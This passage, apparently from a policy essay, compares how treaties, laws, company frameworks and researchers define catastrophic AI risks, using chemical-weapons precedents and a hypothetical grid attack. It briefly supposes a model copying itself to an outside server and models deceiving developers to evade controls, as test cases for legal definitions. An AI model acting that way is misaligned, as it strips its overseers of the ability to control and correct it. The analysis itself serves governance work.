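The participants were also interpreting a binding treaty that every country had ratified and none could leave. Politicians sometimes read non-binding texts like lawyers too, as did the Chilean minister who studied the verbs of the Paris Principles. But the Lotus principle has less force for AI declarations, because most of them ask governments to do something, such as meet or share information, and ban very little. If a new model falls outside the definition that triggers a meeting, governments can still choose to meet. An outdated definition therefore does less damage in a declaration than in a prohibition, as long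 as nobody treats it as a list of what is safe.

### Tear gas and the Geneva Protocol

Canfil supports the experiment with two historical cases. The first is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a treaty of about 350 words that bans the wartime use of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The negotiators seem to have barely discussed tear gas, which their own police forces used.

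In March 1965, news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces had used tear gas in combat, including new compounds much stronger than older ones. American officials argued that these "riot control agents" were more humane than ordinary weapons because they were not meant to kill. One of them, however, was known to kill at least one or two people in a hundred. Critics answered that the protocol's wording made no exception for non-lethal gases, and even close allies complained to the White House.

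The United States had signed the protocol but not ratified it. President Nixon's officials wanted to ratify it to gain more influence in talks on a new chemical weapons treaty, and in 1969 they reviewed whether the United States could do so and still use tear gas in war. They concluded that the "balance of opinion" was probably against them. Only Australia and Portugal would openly support the American reading. President Ford eventually renounced the use of riot control agents in war, except for some defensive uses, and the United States ratified the protocol.

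The general wording survived a technology its drafters had not considered, as the theory predicts. But the United States took about ten years to concede, and by then its war in Vietnam was over or nearly over. It also conceded because it wanted something from the other parties. A state with no interest in joining could have kept its own reading for longer.

When governments wrote the next treaty, they added a specific rule for a case that the general one had left open to argument. In Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party undertakes "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare" (text published by NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction). The police may still use tear gas, since the convention permits law enforcement.

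### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Canfil presents the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention as the opposite case. Its annex lists chemicals in great detail but did not include novichok, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. In March 2018 an attacker used novichok in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a Russian who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. According to Canfil, other states could not find Russia in breach because novichok was not listed.

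This misdescribes the convention, which is overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Article II, as published by the OPCW, defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on living processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, whatever its origin. Novichok plainly meets this definition. The introduction to the lists, reprinted in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), also states that the lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

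Britain relied on this immediately. Ten days after the attack, Ambassador Peter Wilson told the OPCW's Executive Council that it violated the convention's basic prohibition on using chemical weapons (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson*, 2018). Wilson said Russian officials had replied that the British case rested on lies and had raised procedural objections. Three weeks later, the UK delegation complained of more than 24 contradictory Russian explanations (*Statement by the Delegation of the United Kingdom*, 2018). Neither British statement mentions a Russian argument that the substance was not on the list. The second describes two victims as still in hospital. Both Skripals survived, although Canfil writes that they died.

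Chlorine shows even more clearly why the drafters did not rely on a list. It has never been on one, and a ban on possessing it would stop towns from using it to disinfect their water. Yet Chemistry World notes that its use in Syria breached the convention, as the Salisbury attack did. Stewart, in *90th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, cites investigators' conclusion that an attacker had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma. A definition based on purpose can allow chlorine for water treatment and prohibit it as a weapon. Russia vetoed UN Security Council action over earlier chlorine attacks, and no change to the definition's wording would have prevented that.

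Correcting the account weakens the contrast between the two treaties but helps the theory. Both treaties contained general prohibitions that covered weapons the drafters had not listed. Two cases about chemical weapons are still a narrow basis for a theory of all technology. Canfil used seven cases in *System Shocks*, the 2021 dissertation in which he first developed the argument.

### A general clause with an annex

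Lawyers can get some of the benefits of both broad and precise wording by putting a general rule in the main text and a detailed list in an annex that can be changed separately. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this. Its general clause defines what counts as a chemical weapon, and its annex lists, in three schedules, the chemicals that governments and inspectors have to track. Using novichok as a weapon was already illegal before it was added to Schedule 1, but adding it meant that it had to be tracked. States may keep small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, but according to Chemistry World the OPCW monitors those amounts down to the milligram and can also monitor purchases of the ingredients.

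An annex entry can also be general and still have a sharp boundary. The first entry in Schedule 1 is a formula for a whole family of chemicals, of which the nerve agent sarin is one example. Chemists can tell whether a molecule fits the formula, even if nobody has made that molecule. In 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two new families, also sharply defined, that covered at least 300 billion possible molecules, according to an estimate that Canfil cites. These families included many substances of low toxicity, and Russia wanted a much narrower version covering seven substances.

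Changing the lists is easier than changing the main text, but it was not quick:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose two families |
| 14 January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council backs their proposal |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council does not adopt a rival Russian proposal for five families |
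| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference of all parties adopts both proposals by consensus |
| 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect |

CBW Events, which chronicles chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, reports that many delegations accepted four of Russia's families but doubted whether the fifth belonged on the list. Russia eventually dropped it. Two decisions resulted, OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms that nobody voted against either. So Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, had a large say in the list but could not prevent additions to it.

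The process took 27 months from the attack, and the new list soon proved incomplete. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with another novichok agent, which Canfil reports was not on the list. Without the general clause, states would have had to repeat the process to cover that agent.

### Three ways to define a dangerous model

AI declarations so far have neither a general clause that defines severe risk nor an annex. Suppose that governments at Bletchley had promised in November 2023 to consult each other about any model that threatened computer security, and had to choose between three definitions of such a model:

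| Definition | In November 2023 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Clear, and probably covered no existing model | Still clear, but misses capable models trained with less |
| Can break into a protected network without human help | Clear once governments agree on a test | Covers recent break-ins, but misses other ways to defeat security |
| Could enable serious damage to other countries' computer systems | Open to dispute | Covers both, and still open to dispute |

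The first definition uses a threshold from President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations by computer chips). Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and officials can apply the threshold without a theory of what makes a model dangerous. The threshold works as long as capability increases with computation at a roughly constant rate.

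That rate has not been constant. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American models on many of the developer's own tests. DeepSeek said that the model used 37 billion parameters at a time (the adjustable numbers inside it) and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

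6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about one-thirtieth of the American figure. Three months earlier, OpenAI had released o1, a model that improves its answers by computing for longer after it receives a question. A limit on training computation does not count this later computation. A fixed limit also becomes too broad as cheaper chips let companies train larger models that have no unusual ability to do harm. Governments can raise or lower the limit, but neither change corrects both errors.

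A definition based on capability would have survived these changes, because it does not depend on how the model became able to break into a network. The OpenAI model that entered part of an Australian Medicare service in June 2026 would probably have met it. But the definition would have missed the weaknesses in widely used cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December. Finding a mathematical flaw differs from breaking into a network, although it may endanger far more networks. The test would also need regular replacement, since a network that counted as well protected in 2023 may not now.

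Only the definition based on effect would clearly have included the cryptographic discovery, but it would also have caused the most arguments. In 2023, one government could have said that any good programming model "could enable" serious damage, while another could have said that none could. The same disagreement could recur with each new model, and the experiment suggests that lawyers would not all agree on the answer.

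The Chemical Weapons Convention relies heavily on purpose, which is harder to use as a criterion for AI. Someone who stores ten tonnes of nerve agent cannot plausibly claim to be doing medical research, because research doesn't require that much. But a general-purpose model can find a software flaw in order to repair it or to exploit it, and an inspector has no comparable quantity to measure. Purpose also has little to do with loss of control, which nobody intends. A purpose clause could work for a person who misuses a model, but likely effect is a better basis for defining risks from the model itself.

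The convention's structure suggests a way to combine the three. The general clause could describe the effect governments want to prevent, and an annex could list capability tests and a computation figure that would require a developer to report or test further. A model below the figure would be exempt from the routine duty but still covered by the general clause. The drafters would need to state this plainly, as the OPCW's schedules do, or companies would treat the annex as the definition. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has some of these features. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can designate models below that figure and change the figure itself.

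An annex would have to change faster than the chemical schedules did. In the twenty-seven months between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, developers released and replaced several generations of models. A non-binding annex needs no ratification, which should save time, but someone must be responsible for revising it.

Speed would not help with dangers the drafters don't know about. The Soviet government kept novichok secret while it negotiated the convention, and the United States, which had reportedly known of the possibility since 1990, did not raise it for fear of exposing its intelligence sources. AI companies also know things about their unreleased models that governments don't, and some may prefer to leave a new capability off the list. Canfil expects states confident of a lasting technological lead to favour rules that age badly, since other states then have to bargain for new ones.

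## Whether existing definitions of the risks agree

Governments can write a useful annex of dangerous capabilities only if they know enough about those capabilities. At Bletchley they described the capabilities behind frontier risks as "not fully understood". In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), Chinese and foreign specialists similarly write that catastrophic risks "remain insufficiently understood in terms of the conditions that could trigger them".

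That claim is about causes and, like the Bletchley wording, does not prevent anyone from defining the harm. The same specialists define catastrophic risks as those with widespread consequences that are hard to reverse and might threaten humanity's survival. They also recommend setting capability thresholds in advance. A better test of whether the risks can be defined is to compare the definitions that legislators, regulators and companies have already written.

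### The wording now in force

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk". To qualify, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on a model. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, amended the Act's list of definitions but left this one unchanged. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign, specifies four systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

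The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" in two parts, and a risk has to satisfy both. A model must foreseeably and materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
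- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harm and the three kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough to meet the definition. That reading would make the law far broader, because a model that escaped its developer's control for a minute and hurt nobody would pose a catastrophic risk.

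New York's RAISE Act has the same definition (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026) but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Two bodies under China's internet regulator published the country's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that covers nearly thirty risks and may lead to binding standards. The framework grades risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it.

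Companies and researchers have set much higher thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives "several million fatalities" as an example of a catastrophe.

| Definition | Status | Severity threshold |
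|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Binding | "Significant" impact on the EU market, with no figure |
| EU code, four specified risks | Voluntary | No figure |
| California, "catastrophic risk" | Binding | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| New York, "catastrophic risk" | Binding from January 2027 | Same as California |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Guidance | No deaths or money among the three grading factors |
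| OpenAI, "severe harm" (April 2025) | Company policy | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Chin, "catastrophic risk" | Academic | Several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order |

The word "catastrophic" therefore covers events that differ in size by a factor of tens of thousands. A declaration that warns of "catastrophic" harm, as the Bletchley text does, is consistent with all of these figures.

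### CBRN weapons

The definitions are closest on weapons of mass destruction. Each describes the danger as a model helping someone obtain or use a weapon when they otherwise could not. According to Chin, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, puts CBRN first among the three domains on which it sees consensus, ahead of advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour.

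The texts describe the model's contribution differently. Under the EU code, a model poses this risk if it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increases the harm they could do, at any stage from design to use. In California and New York, the test is whether the help is "expert-level". Help can meet one test without meeting the other, because the EU test concerns its effect and the state test its quality. An explanation of basic laboratory technique might lower the barriers for a beginner without being expert-level, while a professional chemist might receive expert-level advice and learn nothing from it.

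Companies have tended to define the threshold by who receives the help. Anthropic's May 2025 policy set one at significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. OpenAI's April 2025 framework used a similar test for biological and chemical threats, based on help to novices. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, since replaced, described the risk simply as a model assisting in the preparation or execution of an attack.

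The definitions are harder to apply to a model that turns published papers on a dangerous virus into a guide that a student could follow. The guide would probably lower the barriers enough to meet the EU code's definition. California's definition excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form", so its courts might have to decide whether a step-by-step guide is substantially similar to the scattered papers behind it. OpenAI compared a model's help with what people could do using the tools available in 2021. All three tests measure what the model adds, but against different baselines, and negotiators could resolve the difference by choosing one.

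They would also have to settle some differences in scope. The EU code covers accidents, such as a careless laboratory releasing a pathogen that a model helped it modify, whereas Chin treats CBRN risk as intentional. The Chinese passage that Sheehan and Singer translate includes missiles, and it names "extremist groups and terrorists" as the people who might acquire the knowledge. These differences affect borderline cases. If a terrorist group released a nerve agent with a model's expert help and killed sixty people, the EU code and both American laws would cover the attack.

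### Cyberattacks

The texts also agree that AI-enabled hacking is a serious risk, but they differ on what the model has to do. The EU code covers "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for example by finding software flaws automatically or writing the programs that exploit them, even if a person is in charge throughout. The California and New York definitions cover only attacks that the model itself carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

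If skilled hackers used a model to work ten times faster, the European definition would therefore cover this use and the American one would not. This exclusion is odd because the American wording on weapons does cover a model that only helps a person. Legislators may have wanted to avoid holding developers responsible for every hacker who uses a programming assistant, but they could have done that with the severity threshold alone.

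Companies' thresholds are closer to the European approach. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework counted assistance with an attack. OpenAI's lower cyber threshold in April 2025 covered a model that could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting important flaws. This threshold depended on what the model could do, whether or not a person would be watching.

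### One attack on a power grid

Suppose that in January 2027, after New York's law has taken effect, a criminal gang uses a leading American model to break into the control system of an EU country's electricity grid, causing a four-day blackout. The developer trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it is a "frontier model" in both states. The developer has also signed the EU code. Thirty people die, nobody else is seriously injured, and the damage to equipment and buildings comes to $2 billion.

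Most of the definitions describe risks, and this is an event, so the test is whether it is the kind of harm that each definition is about. The answer depends partly on how the gang used the model:

| Definition | A gang member directs each step | The gang sets a goal and leaves the model to work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Probably met | Probably met |
| EU code, cyber offence | Met | Met |
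| California and New York, catastrophic risk | Not met | Met |
| OpenAI, severe harm (April 2025) | Not met | Not met |
| Chin, catastrophic risk | Not met | Not met |
| World Internet Conference, catastrophic risk | Not met | Not met |
| World Internet Conference, AI incident | Met | Met |

Recital 110, an explanatory passage of the EU's AI Act, lists "disruptions of critical sectors" among the effects of systemic risk. It is still unclear whether the risk was specific to the most advanced capabilities. The developer's lawyers could argue that it was not if a model from two years earlier could have done the same work.

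Under the California and New York definitions, thirty deaths are too few, but the property damage is enough by itself. Whether the attack qualifies then depends on how the gang supervised the model, even though the victims and the damage are the same either way. If a gang member approved every command, the attack does not qualify, because it had human oversight and the model was obeying its user rather than evading control.

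The result also depends on the kind of loss. If $1.5 billion of the total were sales that factories lost during the blackout, only $500 million might count as damage to property, and even the unattended attack could fall short. Both laws define property to include "intangible property", so one could argue that lost sales count. An earlier version of the California bill, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, counted damage to "rights in money or property", which may have been broader. With 21 serious injuries, the kind of loss would no longer matter, because the dead and injured would total 51.

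OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is about a hundred times higher than the harm from this attack. But the model that carried it out unattended would probably have crossed the company's capability threshold before the gang used it, since a grid's control system should be a reasonably well-defended target. A company's own policy could thus have required it to protect the model more strongly, even though the attack was not "severe harm". Framework 2.0 would presumably give a high grade to a capable system used on a power grid, but its three factors set no threshold for deciding whether this attack was severe.

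Reporting duties differ more sharply. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. A blackout that ends after four days is not irreversible, so five days is the safer reading, even though the two-day limit seems meant for blackouts. California allows 15 days to report harm from a catastrophic risk, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a gang member directed each step, however, the attack is not a critical safety incident under California law, so the developer would have to report it to the EU within a week but would not have to report it to California.

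Companies' frameworks could also miss a disaster that crosses from one hazard into another. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that companies' triggers are "siloed by hazard category" and gives the example of a cyber disruption that undermines biosafety in research laboratories. If the disruption caused a blackout that stopped the ventilation keeping a virus inside a laboratory, people could die in the resulting outbreak. A company's biological threshold would not apply, because no model had helped anyone make the virus, and its cyber threshold might not cover the outbreak.

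### Loss of control

If the model had attacked the grid against the wishes of everyone involved, the American laws would apply, and there would be no argument about supervision. But the definitions agree much less on what loss of control is.

The EU code defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and doesn't require that anyone be hurt. California and New York refer to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and count this as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report described scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

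These are three different situations, as a smaller incident shows. A model could copy itself to a rented server abroad and run there for six hours before engineers found and deleted it, without harming anyone. This would fit the EU code's definition, because the developer could not reliably shut the model down during those hours. The developer would also have to report the incident within five days, because the code treats a model copying itself out of secure storage as a cybersecurity breach.

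California would probably not require a report. Its category of "loss of control" incidents requires a death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get round controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The event also falls outside the International AI Safety Report's description, because the engineers regained control. Mengesha says companies lack explicit triggers for a similar case, in which a model escapes but fails to improve itself.

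China's Framework 2.0 calls for a control system that lets humans "retain the final decision-making authority", with circuit breakers for extreme situations. Humans can lose that authority even if they can still switch the system off. If a benefits agency let a model decide every claim for ten years, until no employee remembered how to assess one, officials could still shut the model down immediately, but in practice they would have given up the final decision. Chin distinguishes gradual from sudden loss of control and notes that developers typically base their capability assessments on the sudden kind.

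The framework also uses "loss of control" in another sense. It warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that dangerous knowledge might spread to terrorists. An American official who received a Chinese warning about "loss of control" could think a model had escaped when the warning was about a leaked recipe for nerve agent. Context would usually make the meaning clear, but perhaps not in a short message.

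Other texts name abilities that might lead to loss of control instead of defining the loss itself. The Frontier Model Forum's domain is "advanced autonomous behavior", but a model can work alone for a week and still do exactly what its operators want. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 focused on the point at which a model could reason about reaching its goals well enough to potentially undermine human control. The World Internet Conference lists deception and self-replication alongside loss of control. Even if governments agreed on a test for deception, they would still not know whether the six-hour escape counted as loss of control.

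### Manipulation

The main disagreement about manipulation is whether it belongs on the list at all. The EU code includes the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" when it targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. This may involve persuasion, deception or messages tailored to individuals. The code sets no threshold for the number of people targeted or the amount of harm.

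California and New York have no equivalent. Their laws would cover manipulation only if it was also one of the listed crimes and a model committed it unsupervised. They could cover a model that tricked pensioners into handing over $2 billion, as theft by false pretences, if a court treated the thefts as a single incident. They would not cover a model that changed the result of an election by lying to ten million voters, unless the deception led to casualties or lost property on the same scale.

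Manipulation is not among the Frontier Model Forum's three domains either. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories its framework tracks, but Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

The Chinese government has long regulated what it calls information content, and Sheehan and Singer consider control over politically sensitive content the main driver of its binding AI rules. Chinese regulators want to limit content that challenges the party, while the EU code warns that manipulation could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. A chatbot that used accurate information to persuade a million people to criticise their government might greatly concern Chinese regulators but hardly concern the EU. The two might agree more easily on emotional dependence on human-like AI systems, which Framework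 2.0 also raises as a concern.

### Facts, values and legal purposes

Some of these differences come from uncertainty about facts. Evaluators do not know exactly how much a given model helps a novice with a pathogen. The EU's Joint Research Centre reports that safety benchmarks for systemic risks are still in development, and proposes combining them with capability triggers. The International AI Safety Report found in January 2025 that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. But two governments can use the same definition of a risk and still disagree about its likelihood.

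The severity thresholds are mostly value judgements. The earlier California bill set one at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. By September 2025, the California State Assembly's *SB 53* had lowered this to more than 50 but kept the $1 billion threshold for damage. It is hard to think of a scientific finding that would justify halving the first and not changing the second, so legislators seem to have treated the casualty figure as a matter of choice.

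Each pair of figures also implies an amount of property damage treated as equivalent to harm to one person. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. OpenAI's figures, thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars, give something like $100 million per person. These ratios may be unintended, but a declaration with thresholds for both deaths and money would also imply one.

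California's law separates technical questions from political ones fairly well. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether new technology calls for updating the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. The duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. Officials with technical knowledge can therefore propose a better figure than 10²⁶ operations, but elected legislators still decide how many deaths make a risk catastrophic.

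Other differences arise because the texts serve different legal purposes. The stated purpose of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is to improve "the functioning of the internal market", which explains why a systemic risk has to affect the EU market. Read literally, this definition might exclude a disaster confined to Peru. California and New York exclude lawful activity by the US federal government, probably because states have little power to regulate it. The World Internet Conference's report leaves out military uses.

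The right threshold also depends on what happens when a developer crosses it. A developer that reaches California's threshold has to assess, publish and report, which is a relatively light burden, so a low number makes sense. OpenAI's figures guide decisions about whether a model is safe enough to deploy, where a low number could block many useful products. Someone could consistently support a threshold of 50 casualties for a reporting duty and several thousand for a ban. The causal test can vary for the same reason. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, the original New York bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of a developer's activities, which is narrower than California's "foreseeable and material risk" and better suited to deciding who pays for damage.

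New York's legislators later dropped their own definition and amended the law to follow California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states now use the same definition. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that California's definition is right. The same caution applies to companies, which read each other's frameworks, and to China, where an expert quoted by China Daily said Framework 2.0 brought the country closer to international norms.

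Agreement that comes from copying is still useful to governments that want common wording. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the EU code and the California law, which suggests that one developer can satisfy both with a single document despite their differences. Negotiators could probably do something similar now for CBRN weapons by taking the shared core, choosing a baseline for measuring a model's help, and leaving each country to attach its own duties. For cyberattacks, they would first have to decide whether the definition still covers an attack when a human is in charge of it.

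Existing texts on loss of control describe different things, so copying one would not be enough. Negotiators would have to choose whether they meant a model that nobody can stop, a model that has escaped briefly, or an institution that no longer makes its own decisions. They could choose without knowing what would trigger any of the three.

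## What a usable risk taxonomy would require

After agreeing on what "loss of control" means, negotiators would still need rules for applying the definition to a particular model and an agreement on what to do next. A risk taxonomy, a system of defined classes with stated rules for assigning risks or events to them, can supply both. In a declaration, it only needs to let officials in different countries classify the same evidence the same way and know what follows, but even a taxonomy that is excellent for research can fail to do this.

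### Why a catalogue is not enough

The AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain with colleagues elsewhere, is probably the most thorough attempt to collect AI risks. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes an earlier version with 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. By March 2026, the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The paper *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks in two ways. The first classifies them by whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The second groups them into seven domains, such as misinformation or malicious use, and 24 subdomains.

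The repository is good for finding omissions, so a negotiator could use it as a checklist. The average source document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, and just 7 per cent of the documents discuss risks from several AI systems interacting.

Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy would be less helpful to an official who had to decide whether to call a meeting. Suppose a model can write a working attack on a bank's network. It fits both the subdomain covering the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons and the one covering AI with dangerous capabilities, including hacking. Slattery and colleagues allow such overlaps, which are harmless in a catalogue. But if only one of the two subdomains required a meeting, the official wouldn't know whether to call one.

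The repository also doesn't record severity or likelihood, so a plagiarised essay and an engineered pandemic can each be one entry. Nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. Slattery and colleagues suggest that the entries give content to vague legal terms such as "high-risk AI systems". The entries would give drafters examples, but a regulator could infer from a risk's inclusion only that somebody thought it worth listing.

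### One unit and a rule for overlaps

A taxonomy should state what kind of thing it classifies. A model's ability to find unknown software flaws is a capability. A criminal's use of the model to enter a hospital's computers is a pathway, the break-in is an event, and the deaths of patients are a harm. The hazard is the potential source of harm, which could be the model or the flaw. Evidence of a capability can exist before anyone releases the model, while evidence of harm arrives last. Two governments that promised to report "cyber risks" could therefore report months apart if one counted capabilities and the other counted harms.

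The World Internet Conference uses five classes of risk: misuse and crime; information integrity; critical systems; social cognition and structural risks; and catastrophic and existential risks. Misuse is a cause, a critical system is a target, and "catastrophic" is a degree of severity. A terrorist attack that used AI against power grids across a continent could belong to all three. The classes work well as chapter headings, but an official could not use them to decide which duty applied.

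Classifying risks by capability suits a promise to consult before anyone is hurt, while classifying them by event suits an incident channel. Governments can do both if they keep two lists and say which list triggers which duty. Some cases will still fit more than one class within a list. Officials can assign these cases to every class that fits and follow the most demanding response, so they don't need to argue about whether a cyberattack that releases a virus from a laboratory is "really" a cyber or a biological matter.

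### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin takes a different approach and describes each risk by seven properties instead of placing it in a single box. The scheme has four steps:

1. Choose the risks. Chin takes six: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict.
2. Give each risk a value on the seven dimensions, or "variable" where a dimension doesn't settle much.
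3. Trace a pathway from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence.
4. Attach safety measures to the values and to points along the pathway.

The table gives Chin's summary values for the four risks closest to those in the declarations.

| Dimension | CBRN | Cyber offence | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: does someone mean to do harm? | Intentional | Intentional | Variable | Unintentional |
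| Competency: does the AI succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | Competent | Competent | Competent | Competent |
| Entity: who acts? | Humans | Variable | AI | Variable |
| Polarity: one agent or several? | Single | Single | Single | Multiple |
| Linearity: a direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades? | Linear | Linear | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach: does harm spread beyond those involved in the activity? | Internalised | Internalised | Internalised | Internalised |
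| Order: a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | First | First | First | First |

Environmental damage and geopolitical conflict differ from all four in having an externalised reach. Geopolitical conflict is also a second-order effect, because it results from the race to develop AI rather than from the use of a model.

For CBRN, the pathway runs from a model with dangerous capabilities, through the release of an agent, to mass injury and death. Governments could intervene early by limiting what a biological design tool can do, or late by preparing for a pandemic. The dimensions also help identify measures, since intentional harm calls for checking who the customers are and unintentional harm calls for analyzing what failed. An official facing an unlisted danger could still classify it along these dimensions and get some ideas about how to respond.

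The scheme works less well as a trigger for joint action. It assigns the same seven values to a nerve-agent attack and to a cyberattack that people direct step by step, although the two require different experts. The values for "reach" are also open to dispute. Chin calls the reach of CBRN risk internalised, meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity. But a pandemic would kill millions of people with no connection to the attacker or the model, so another reader could reasonably choose the opposite value.

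Chin classifies gradual loss of control in two different ways. In the discussion of that risk, competency and order are both "variable", but in the summary table they are "competent" and "first-order". This is probably a slip, but if one careful author can classify the same risk in two ways, two ministries are unlikely to agree without worked examples. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and assigns no severity or probability to the risks. Drafters could use the scheme to check that an annex covers different kinds of risk, but they would need another way to specify when a duty begins.

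### Separate scales and observable signs

Severity and likelihood need separate scales because a combined "risk level" hides what governments disagree about. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths and the near certainty of a thousand deaths have the same expected toll:

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1 × 1,000 = 1,000

A near-certain harm calls for protecting particular people now, while a remote one may call for years of prevention. Two governments might also agree on how bad an engineered pandemic would be but differ a hundredfold in their estimates of its probability. Separate scales for severity and probability would let them record their agreement on the first while they continue to debate the second.

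Officials also need signs they can observe, like those used in public health. According to *Global Public Health Security*, officials assessing an event ask whether it seriously affects public health, is out of the ordinary, could well spread to other countries, and is likely to lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of the four answers are yes, World Health Organization (WHO) rules require the government to report the event within 24 hours of assessing it. Even a single case of a disease on a separate list, which includes smallpox and SARS, must always be reported.

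Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, applied the four questions to 175 past disease events. One investigator used only the information available at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern. The rule caught 44 of the 46 that were, but it also flagged 80 of the 129 that were not. The investigator and the panel agreed on the four questions to very different extents:

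- 50 per cent of the time on whether the event was serious;
- 58 per cent on whether it was unusual or unexpected;
- 81 per cent on international spread;
- 96 per cent on travel or trade restrictions.

AI declarations often use the word "serious", but when it was applied to disease outbreaks, assessments matched the experts' judgements no more often than two coin tosses would match. Some of the mismatch reflects the difficulty of predicting an outbreak, since the experts knew how each one had ended. But Edelstein and colleagues also blame the breadth of the word, and recommend tightening the definitions of "serious" and "unusual" first if WHO wants fewer false alarms. It is much easier to tell whether a disease has crossed a border. The AI equivalents would be facts such as whether a model reached a system outside the developer's control, or whether it completed an attack without help.

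### Measuring agreement, in more than one language

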